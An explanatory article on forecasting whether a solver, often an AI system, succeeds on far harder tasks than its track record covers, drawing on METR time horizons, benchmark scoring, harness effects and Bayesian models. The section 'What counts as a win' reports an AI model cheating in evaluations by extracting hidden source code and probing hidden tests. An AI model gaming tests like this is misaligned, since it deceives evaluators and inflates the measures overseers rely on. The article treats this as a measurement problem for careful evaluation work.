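# Predicting success on much harder problems from a record of wins and losses

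## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A track record is a list of the tasks someone has attempted, with the outcome of each. Statisticians understand well how to predict the next outcome from a track record when the next task resembles the earlier ones, but often it doesn't. For example, a foundation that has read a mathematician's published theorems may want to know her chances of proving a famous open conjecture. A company that trusts an AI system with an afternoon of programming may want to give it a project of several weeks. In both cases, the new problem is much harder than anything in the record. The methods for such forecasts come from statistics, educational testing theory and survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail.

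Suppose a solver, which can be a person, a team or an AI system, has completed 8 of 10 tasks that take a skilled human one hour and 5 of 10 tasks that take a skilled human four hours. Given this record, what is the chance that it completes a target problem that would take a skilled human 64 hours?

Defensible methods applied to the same twenty outcomes give answers from under 0.01% to over 60%. A forecaster who counts all twenty attempts equally gets the high figure, because 13 of them succeeded. A forecaster who assumes that the solver runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work gets the low figure.

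This form of the question comes from a 2013 thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended his organisation's chances of solving a very hard research problem. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, replied that if the problems were equally hard, at least as far as anyone could tell in advance, one could use the record of wins and losses "straightforwardly", but that "generalizing to much higher difficulty is still dubious".

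### Three predictions from one record

People who argue from track records often confuse three predictions: success on the next task from the same pool, success on another attempt at a task the solver has already failed, and success on a task much harder than any in the record. The twenty outcomes support these predictions to very different degrees.

If a new four-hour task comes from the same source as the earlier ten and is chosen in the same way, and the solver works under the same conditions, then 5 successes in 10 is direct evidence for a forecast near 50%, with no theory of difficulty needed. But the sample is small. The standard exact 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so the solver's true success rate on such tasks could be well above or below 50%.

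"The same pool" is also a stricter condition than it sounds. Much of the recent data here comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that gives AI systems tasks that human professionals have also attempted while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole and not just by an automatic test. In November 2026 METR added work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. A long run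 of wins on checkable code would have been a poor guide to that result, however long the tasks were.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems at OpenAI and Google handle far shorter pieces of real research work than the well-known charts imply. He compares the companies' data on internal AI performance partly with extrapolations of METR's chart, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation and some from the difference between test tasks and office work. Either way, four-hour tasks from a test suite and from someone's job don't automatically belong in the same pool of results.

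If the solver retries one of the five four-hour tasks it failed, its chance of success may no longer be 50%, because two different kinds of solver could have produced the record. One has a 50% chance on every four-hour task, including on a retry. The other can always do half of such tasks and never the rest, so a retry would fail. With one attempt at each task, both solvers have the same chance of scoring 5 out of 10, so we can't distinguish them from the total alone.

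Repeated attempts at the same task do distinguish them, and METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance on each attempt at a mixed task. Its chance on a new task from this pool is then also 50%. After one failure, though, the odds are two to one that the task is one the agent never solves, and its chance on a second attempt falls to about 17%. This figure is rough, because "never" may only mean "not in six tries".

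The pattern also appears in systems other than GPT-5. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, looking at sets of repeated runs by one system on one task. If a task's length alone determined the chance of success and each run were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So a failure is evidence about that particular task, beyond its effect on the average. This assumes that nothing changes between attempts. The earlier failure is weaker evidence if a person has since studied what went wrong, or if a system has better tools on the second attempt.

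The 64-hour task is sixteen times as long as the longest task the solver has tried. If longer tasks are on average no easier than shorter ones, the record gives a rough upper limit, because the chance of success at 64 hours is no higher than the chance at four. Estimating how far below that limit the chance falls requires an assumption about how success declines as tasks get harder.

### Difficulty, ability and the curve that connects them

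A problem's difficulty depends on who is solving it and on the time and tools they have. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, for example, is tedious by hand but easy with a computer. Unless a forecaster specifies the solver, time and tools, a record of wins and losses can't be evidence for or against the claim that a problem is "hard".

The hours in the running example measure difficulty for humans, as METR's do. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can, and it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. They are new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times,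 since a thousand people could share them out. A long task in its sense is a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. The 64-hour target is a task of that type.

Tasks that take humans longer are generally also harder for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts need strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, which is why human time can serve as a scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task for AI systems from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared it with human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty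 for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the time by ten. A forecaster who knows that the target task takes a human 64 hours still has to work out how hard it is for the AI system.

Ability is a number that places a solver on the same scale as the tasks. A common convention defines it as the difficulty at which the solver succeeds half the time, so the solver in the example has an ability of four hours. It summarises performance on one sort of task under one set of conditions, so it can change when the solver gets more time or better tools, and it may not apply to other kinds of work.

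The success curve connects the two by giving the solver's chance of success at each level of difficulty. It normally slopes downward. The running example supplies two rough points on such a curve, 80% at one hour and 50% at four. Each point is an average over tasks of that length, which is also how Nguyen and Fithian define the curve. The chance of success on an individual task can be far above or below the average, as it was for GPT-5. A forecaster who knows only a task's length should use the average, but one who has read the task or watched the solver fail at it has more information.

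The time horizon is the task length at which a solver's success curve reaches a chosen rate. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80%, which for the solver in the example are four hours and one hour. These hours are how long the tasks take humans, though the name misleads people into reading them as how long a system can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

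Horizons have also been growing. Newsroom America reports that the length of task the leading models can complete has doubled every four months. If this trend holds, a four-hour horizon will reach 64 hours after four doublings, and some later system will have an even chance at 64-hour tasks in sixteen months. The running example keeps the solver fixed, so it needs the current solver's chance of success, which the trend doesn't provide.

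A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. For a new four-hour task, the natural class is the ten earlier ones. The record has no such class for the 64-hour task, so the forecaster has to look elsewhere, perhaps to other solvers with similar records who went on to attempt something sixteen times longer. The forecaster must choose which solvers count as similar, and people disagree about how to choose. *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* uses start-ups as an example. One can begin with the success rate of all founders, narrow it to founders who have experience or have started a company before, and then add the judgment of leading investors. Each narrowing makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. In the thread, Yudkowsky objected to the whole habit of reasoning from reference classes, which he thought could discourage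 people from attempting things merely because most people like them had failed.

### Inside and beyond the tested range

The tested range is the span of difficulty the record covers, here from one hour to four. A forecast within that range is an interpolation, and one beyond it is an extrapolation.

Suppose the rates of 80% at one hour and 50% at four hours were exactly right. If the success rate falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success on a two-hour task must be between 50% and 80%, so a forecast of 65% can be wrong by at most 15 points. At 64 hours, the same reasoning allows anything from 0% to 50%, and only the shape of the curve can narrow that range. A thousand more attempts at one-hour and four-hour tasks would measure those two rates almost perfectly but leave the chance at 64 hours nearly as uncertain as before.

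In METR's data, success hardly falls as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. For a forecaster who had only those tasks, the obvious extrapolation would put five-hour tasks at about the same success rate. That would be badly wrong, because success starts falling again just past 30 minutes, and nothing in the shorter tasks' results would have revealed this. Nguyen and Fithian likewise argue that there is no reason, before anyone has looked, to expect tasks longer than the present ones to keep to the roughly straight line seen so far. The next stretch could be unusually flat or steep.

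One remedy is to extend the range of task lengths. METR's original suite had tasks of up to about 30 human hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks estimated to take people far longer, as Newsroom America reports. That turns some old extrapolations into interpolations. It also raises the upper limit of the range, and human times near the new limit are harder to get. Even in the earlier suite, Nguyen and Fithian note, 29% of the tasks had no valid timing from human attempts, and METR used an expert's figure instead.

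A forecast for the 64-hour task therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tasks in the record are similar enough to count together. The answer above 60% assumes an extreme form of this, treating one-hour and four-hour tasks as interchangeable. Even the modest claim of "50% at four hours" requires some similarity, since five easy tasks and five impossible ones would give the same total. The second assumption is that the relation between difficulty and success continues past the hardest task tried. The answer below 0.01% depends heavily on this, because it applies a constant hourly risk to sixty hours in which nobody has observed this solver work. Given enough attempts and some repeats, a forecaster can check the first assumption against the record, but can't check the second until the solver tries something longer than four hours.

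## Assembling the record of wins and losses

The running example starts from two numbers, 8 of 10 and 5 of 10. To get these numbers, someone had to decide what counted as a success, whose work it was and which attempts to include. In a recent case, one such decision changed an AI system's measured ability by a factor of more than twenty.

### What counts as a win

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model in the same agent setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model dug out hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another, it rigged its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The 50% time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

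| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

A 64-hour task is far beyond the model's horizon if runs with cheating count as failures, close to it if those runs are discarded, and well within it if they count as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

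Suppose that in the running example, the solver got two of its five wins on four-hour tasks by reading an answer file that the testers had left accessible. Its success rate at four hours could then be recorded as 30% (3 of 10), 38% (3 of 8) or 50% (5 of 10). Recording 30% means assuming that the solver would have failed both tasks honestly, which nobody observed. Recording 38% means assuming that those two tasks were like the other eight, which is doubtful if solvers cheat mostly when they can't make progress honestly. Recording 50% is right only if the 64-hour project will also have an answer file to find. The best remedy is to remove the file and run the two tasks again, or to use new tasks if the solver remembers the answers. If neither is possible, 30% is the safer entry.

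All of this assumes someone notices the cheating. METR searches its runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before changing a score. Any cheating they miss stays in the record as a success. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a forecaster can't correct for cheating with one fixed rate per model.

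Wins can be hard to count even when nobody cheats. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which AI developers now use as tests. One team ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of such problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, because some cover one part of a problem or a variant of it. They regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. A forecaster can honestly count nine, seven or four wins, as long as they count the attempts in the same unit.

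### Partial credit

An agent can do part of a long task without finishing it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a test of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and an old report. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Scoring software checks the final result of each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. The best system in the June 2026 paper, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Both figures come from the same runs, so they imply that the agent earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

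*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so comparing it with the 20.6% would wrongly suggest that AI agents went within months from finishing a fifth of such tasks to finishing nearly three-quarters. Even the 54.8% is a poor match, because OpenAI used a later release of the test, included only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% on that subset, so the launch post supports a gain of about seven points.

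There is no formula for converting between partial scores and full-completion rates. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists an agent from the company Simular with a partial score of 73.0%, close to Astra's 72.6%, and a full-completion rate of 28.25%. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reported those numbers itself. Astra may therefore also complete far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks, but we can't tell how many from these numbers.

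The benchmark's developers sensibly added partial credit, because a pass-or-fail rule gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed a final check. But partial scores can mislead when they are used to predict success on longer tasks. An agent that passes each of 27 checkpoints with an independent 95% chance has an expected partial score of 95%, but completes the whole task only 25% of the time. Real checkpoints aren't independent, and mistakes tend to cluster on particular tasks, but the gap between partial scores and completion rates still grows with task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models that the developers plotted completed any task of more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high.

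To predict whether the solver will finish the 64-hour task, a forecaster should record only finished tasks as wins. Partial scores are worth keeping in a separate column because they can show whether the losses were near misses.

### Who the solver is

An AI model can't play a game or edit a file on its own. It works through a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around the model that determines which tools it can use, what it remembers between requests and how it handles a long history. The record of wins and losses therefore measures the model and harness together.

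Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, can depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

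*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had reported the same effect for an earlier model. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

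ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, one to compare models under the same minimal conditions with the standard harness and the other to measure what a model can do with its provider's own tools. A forecast should use results from the harness that the solver will have on the target problem, without mixing in results from the other. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. None of these percentages is a share of games won, because ARC Prize's score also depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. A record of wins and losses therefore needs the results for each game.

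Mixing harnesses within one record can distort the slope that an extrapolation depends on. If the solver in the running example did the one-hour tasks with a good harness and the four-hour tasks with a poor one, some of the fall in its success rate comes from the harness rather than the length of the tasks. Similarly, a mathematician who proved her easier theorems with a strong co-author and attempted the harder ones alone has two records, and the forecaster needs to know whether she will have the co-author's help next time.

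### Attempts missing from the record

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little incentive to say so, and that the failures they do report spread less widely than successes. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because the total number of attempts is unknown.

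Suppose a laboratory announces that its system has solved five open problems. Its success rate is 50% if it tried 10 problems but 2.5% if it tried 200 (with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 6%), and the announcement would be the same either way. Publishing a few failures doesn't reveal the true rate, because a laboratory that disclosed all five successes but only five of its 195 failures would appear to have solved 5 out of 10, the same as the solver's record on four-hour tasks.

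When all the successes are public, a forecaster can correct for this with a short formula:

true odds of success = published odds × share of failures published

A published record of 5 successes in 10 attempts gives odds of 1 to 1. If the laboratory published only half its failures, the true odds are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. If it published a tenth of them, the chance is about 9%. The share of failures published is usually a guess, but trying several values shows how much the forecast depends on it.

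In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a proof that Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open math problem. The same article described a new database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that logs failed attempts as well as successful ones. From that database, Tao put the success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent, with most of the successes among the easier ones. The rate is out of date because systems have improved since, but it shows how much the impression from a headline can differ from the full record in the same month.

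Even when the denominator is known, a success rate is misleading if the numerator counts something different. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled "open" and classed 13 as addressed. Only five of the 13 were apparently new solutions by the AI system. For the other eight, the project found existing solutions in the literature, so the "open" labels were unreliable and 13 out of 700 is not a rate of solving open problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) rightly uses its own list of AI-assisted results as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of problems solved.

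A record that includes every attempt can still mislead because of the choice of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* had two people attempt each task and removed any that remained infeasible. This is sensible for a test, but it means that people can do every task, which may not be true of proving a famous conjecture. Naam adds that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. A mathematician also mostly works on problems she thinks she can solve, so her success rate reflects her judgment as well as her skill. It is a better guide to how she will do on the next problem she picks than on one a foundation picks for her.

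The choice of solver can mislead in the same way. Imagine that a thousand solvers each attempt ten four-hour tasks, with a 20% chance of success on each task. About 33 will succeed on five or more by luck. If only those 33 attract attention, every record a forecaster examines will show a success rate of at least 50%, even though each record is complete and accurate. The forecaster should still expect these solvers to succeed on about 20% of their next ten four-hour tasks.

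### Checks that expose a selected record

The most useful check is whether someone fixed the list of tasks before the first attempt. With such a list, a forecaster can look up what happened on each task. Without it, testers can relabel a task that went badly as a "pilot" or a "broken test" and leave it out of the record. If a test really is broken, the testers should remove the task for every solver, including those who passed it. A list of solvers fixed in advance similarly guards against counting only the lucky winners.

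The forecaster also needs a count of all attempts, including repeats. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a software reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Either figure could fairly describe the system, but the first is the relevant one if the solver will have only one chance at the target problem.

Finally, each attempt needs a fixed budget of time and money, and should count as a loss if it runs out of either or someone abandons it early. Otherwise a tester can keep paying for the attempts that look promising and drop the rest without counting them. Adamczewski and Bloom combined all of these checks in a test on open Erdős problems, allowing one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

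From here on, the running example uses a record that would pass. Someone chose the twenty tasks and the solver before any results came in. The solver had one attempt at each task, with the same tools and a fixed budget. The record includes every loss and counts only complete and honest solutions as wins.

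## Checking whether the tasks are alike in difficulty

The quickest forecast from the running example pools the results from the two task lengths, giving 13 wins in 20 attempts, or a 65% success rate. This treats the twenty tasks as exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities don't depend on the tasks' order or identity. Only the total numbers of wins and losses matter, so a win followed by two losses is as probable as two losses followed by a win.

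A forecaster can check whether two tasks are exchangeable by imagining them swapped before the solver attempts them. If the swap would change either forecast, the tasks aren't exchangeable. Two four-hour tasks pass this check if the forecaster knows only their length. A one-hour task and a four-hour task fail it, because a forecaster who knows that longer tasks are usually harder would give the one-hour task a higher chance of success.

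Exchangeable tasks don't have to be equally hard, as long as the forecaster can't tell which are harder. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of outcomes is exchangeable and could go on forever, the forecaster's probabilities are the same as if every attempt had one unknown success rate and the attempts were independent given that rate. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that a finite exchangeable sequence isn't enough for this result. Suppose a tester reveals that the solver can do exactly five of ten shuffled tasks. The order still makes no difference, but each win makes the next one less likely, and after five wins a sixth is impossible.

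### The rule of succession

If there is one unknown success rate f, the forecaster needs a starting opinion about it. The traditional choice is a uniform prior, which makes every value of f from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The forecast after s wins in n attempts then takes three steps:

1. For a given f, the probability of a particular sequence with s wins and n − s losses is fˢ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ˢ.
2. Because the prior is flat, Bayes's rule makes the updated density of f proportional to the same expression. The area under that curve is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, and dividing by it gives a proper density.
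3. The chance of a win on the next attempt is the average of f under this density. Multiplying by f and integrating gives (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)! before the division, and (s + 1)/(n + 2) after it.

This is Laplace's rule of succession, though Thomas Bayes proved it first. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* (Yudkowsky, 2016) also gives a proof without integrals, using Bayes's own example of balls on a billiard table. Suppose a first ball stops at a random point, and 13 of the next 20 balls stop to its left. The next ball can take any of 22 places in the left-to-right order of these 21 balls, counting the two ends, and each place is equally likely. Fourteen of the places are to the left of the first ball, so the chance that the next ball stops on the left is 14/22.

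The running example has the same numbers, so the rule gives a 64% chance of success on the next task. The formula doesn't include task length, so it gives 64% whether the next task takes a human four minutes or 64 hours. This figure therefore can't serve as a forecast for the target. Applied to each length separately, the rule gives 9/12, or 75%, for one-hour tasks and 6/12, or 50%, for four-hour tasks.

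### What other priors change

The uniform prior belongs to a family called beta distributions. A beta prior with parameters a and b makes the forecast (s + a)/(n + a + b), which amounts to adding a wins and b losses to the solver's record. The uniform prior adds one of each, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior because it doesn't depend on whether they express f as a probability or as odds.

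Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another at about 1.8 million to one. Yudkowsky argues that even in Laplace's time, "always" and "never" should perhaps have been considered unusually likely rates. A forecaster can express this by giving some probability to rates of exactly 0 and exactly 1. The table compares the priors on the running example and on an imaginary record of ten failures at 16-hour tasks.

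| Prior | Next task after 13 wins in 20 | Next task after 0 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 63.6% | 8.3% |
| Jeffreys | 64.3% | 4.5% |
| A quarter at 0, a quarter at 1, the rest uniform | 63.6% | 1.3% |

The choice of prior hardly affects the forecast for the mixed record, because a single win rules out the lump at 0 and a single loss rules out the lump at 1, leaving only the uniform part. After ten straight failures, though, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than six, because that outcome is certain under the lump at 0 but has only a 1 in 11 chance under the uniform part. Records of very hard tasks often consist entirely of failures, so forecasts based on them depend heavily on the prior.

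The size of the lump must be based on knowledge of the tasks. A large lump at 0 makes sense if every 16-hour task might need something the solver lacks, such as access to a particular database. It makes less sense if the tasks have little in common beyond their length. The uniform prior also needs justification. It is exactly right for a coin drawn from an urn in which every bias is equally common, but few real collections of tasks have success rates spread that evenly.

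### "As far as one can discern in advance"

Shulman required only that the tasks be equally difficult as far as one can tell in advance, which is a much easier condition to meet than equal difficulty. Even if the tasks differ enormously, their average success rate is a valid forecast for the next one, as long as that task comes from the same pool and the forecaster can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones.

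Microsoft researchers Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an AI agent that has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of the tasks in a pool and an 80% chance on the other quarter. Its average is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%, or 35%. No task in the pool has a 35% chance, but a forecaster who says 35% before each randomly drawn task will be right on average. A second forecaster who can recognise the easy tasks should say 80% for those and 20% for the rest. Both forecasters are well calibrated, but the second's forecasts are more useful.

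The 35% no longer applies once the agent has failed at the task in question. Failures come mostly from the hard tasks, so after one failure the chance of success on a second attempt at the same task is about 25%, and after three failures it is close to 20%. The average also doesn't apply to the 64-hour target in the running example, because the forecaster can tell in advance that this task is longer than any in the record.

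Even for a new task from the pool, the average is only as good as the sample of tasks behind it. Milletarì and Kundu separate the luck of individual attempts from the differences between tasks:

variance of the measured average = (variance between tasks + variance of one attempt ÷ attempts per task) ÷ number of tasks

In their example, a single attempt at each of 25 tasks measures the agent's average with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Eight attempts at each task reduce the error to 5.9 points. More attempts at the same 25 tasks can't bring it below 5.2, because those tasks may include too many easy ones or too few. Spending the same 200 attempts on 200 different tasks would reduce the error to 3.4 points. These figures hold only if the tester draws tasks at random from the pool. If the tester picked an unrepresentative mix, as Milletarì and Kundu warn, more attempts can't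 correct it.

### A short record can't show that tasks are alike

Fisher's exact test is the usual way to check whether results as small as 8 of 10 and 5 of 10 really differ. It calculates how often randomly distributing the 13 wins over the twenty tasks would split them between the two lengths at least as unevenly as 8 and 5. That probability, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.35, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

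A nonsignificant difference in success rates does not show that one-hour and four-hour tasks are equally hard. If the solver's true success rates were 80% on one-hour tasks and 50% on four-hour tasks, Fisher's test with ten tasks of each length would reach p < 0.05 only about 13% of the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would require roughly 45 tasks of each length.

A Bayesian comparison is just as inconclusive. The record is only 1.2 times as probable if each length has its own success rate, with a uniform prior, as it is if both lengths share one rate. The forecaster should therefore rely on what is known about tasks in general. On METR's tasks, the time a human needs strongly predicts whether AI systems succeed, which is a good reason to keep the two lengths separate whatever the result of Fisher's test.

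The record reveals even less about differences among the ten four-hour tasks, because the solver attempted each of them only once.

### Estimating the spread from repeated attempts

The beta-binomial model estimates how much tasks differ in difficulty. It assumes that each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that attempts at the same task are independent given that rate. The average rate is a/(a + b). The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(a + b + 1), which is near 0 if all tasks are alike and near 1 if the solver either always or never solves each task.

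Suppose the testers clear the solver's memory and run the ten four-hour tasks a second time. The solver wins four tasks twice, loses four twice, and wins once and loses once on each of the other two. It has won half of its attempts, so if all the tasks were equally difficult, two attempts at the same task would have different results 50% of the time. The results differed on only 20% of the tasks. The model fits this with a correlation of 0.6, which makes a and b both equal to 1/3. Its forecast for a task on which the solver already has s wins in n attempts is (a + s)/(a + b + n). This gives 50% for a new four-hour task, 20% for one that the solver has failed once and 12.5% for one that it has failed twice. These figures are rough, since even if the solver had a 50% chance on every task, its two results would match on eight or more of the ten about one time in twenty.

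More attempts per task make differences in difficulty clear. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking workflows, had agents attempt each of 25 tasks eight times. Anthropic's Opus passed six tasks every time, never passed eight others and had mixed results on the remaining 11. A single success rate for all the tasks doesn't fit these results. A rate high enough to expect six perfect scores, about 84%, would leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing a given task all eight times. Google's Gemini never passed six of the tasks, so its failures clustered too, but its successes were less repeatable, since it passed no task all eight times.

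The spread also depends on the solver. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for data-science agents, gave three AI models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. On the tasks with a yes-or-no score, repetition barely affected the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it mostly either could or couldn't do a task. Two weaker models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, came close to Astra when one success in five attempts was enough, but fell far behind when all five had to succeed. A failure by either of these two is therefore weaker evidence that the next attempt will fail than a failure by Astra is.

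### A hidden mixture

Suppose a solver has a 50% chance of success per attempt on half the problems in a pool and a 0.1% chance on the other half, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking. Its first attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds about 25% of the time (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 25.05%).

Now suppose the solver fails five times on one problem. The chance of this is 1/32, or about 3%, if the problem is easy and 99.5% if it is hard. Since the two kinds were equally common, the chance that this problem is easy falls from 50% to about 3%. The chance that the sixth attempt succeeds is then 0.03 × 50% + 0.97 × 0.1%, or about 1.6%. A forecast based on the pool's average of 25% would be too high by a factor of about fifteen.

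A beta-binomial model with the same average and the same variance between problems does better than that, but still goes wrong:

| Failures so far on this problem | True chance on the next attempt | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 4.2% |

The two columns agree after one failure because the chance of success on a second attempt depends only on the average and variance of the success rates. Later attempts also depend on the rest of the distribution. The beta curve puts many problems at intermediate rates of 5% or 10%, but the real pool has none. The beta model would fit data from two attempts per problem perfectly, so those data wouldn't reveal the error.

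The same effect appears across a whole pool when the solver finishes the easy problems first. Suppose the solver attempts each unsolved problem in a pool of 1,000 once per round. It solves about 250 in the first round, 125 in the second and 63 in the third. After ten rounds it has solved about 504, including almost all the easy ones. The next hundred rounds add only about 48. The solver is as good as it was at the start, but nearly all the remaining problems are hard.

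Mathematicians have usually attempted famous open problems many times, so the ones still unsolved tend to be harder. Newly set problems haven't been filtered this way, so a solver's record on them will overstate the solver's chances on open problems, even if both sets looked equally hard when they were written. The overstatement will be smaller if the solver's methods differ from those of everyone who failed.

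### Exponential on each problem, a power law over the set

Real pools rarely have just two kinds of problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens when difficulty varies continuously. They began with a puzzle about language models that make many attempts at each problem and need only one success. If the chance per attempt is p, then k independent attempts all fail with a probability of (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. At p = 10%, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. But Brown and colleagues had found in 2024 that over a whole set of problems, failure fell only as a power law, k⁻ᵇ, in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces failure by the same factor. (Strictly, they measured the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate once failures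 are rare.)

Averaging over problems explains the difference. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A problem with success rate p remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average of this over all problems is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. By the hundredth attempt, the model has almost certainly solved every problem with a rate well above 1%, so the remaining failures come from problems with rates near or below 1%. After a thousand attempts, they come from problems with rates near or below 0.1%. The failure rate falls slowly because there are always some problems with even lower success rates.

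Schaeffer and colleagues proved that failure follows a power law with exponent b at large k if, and under mild technical conditions only if, the density of single-attempt success rates is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. This means the share of problems with a success rate below some small x must shrink in proportion to xᵇ. With b = 0.5, problems with success rates below 0.01% are a tenth as common as those with rates below 1%, and a hundredfold increase in attempts reduces failure tenfold. The hidden mixture doesn't meet this condition. Its failure rate drops quickly to about 50%, is still 45% after a hundred attempts and eventually falls exponentially.

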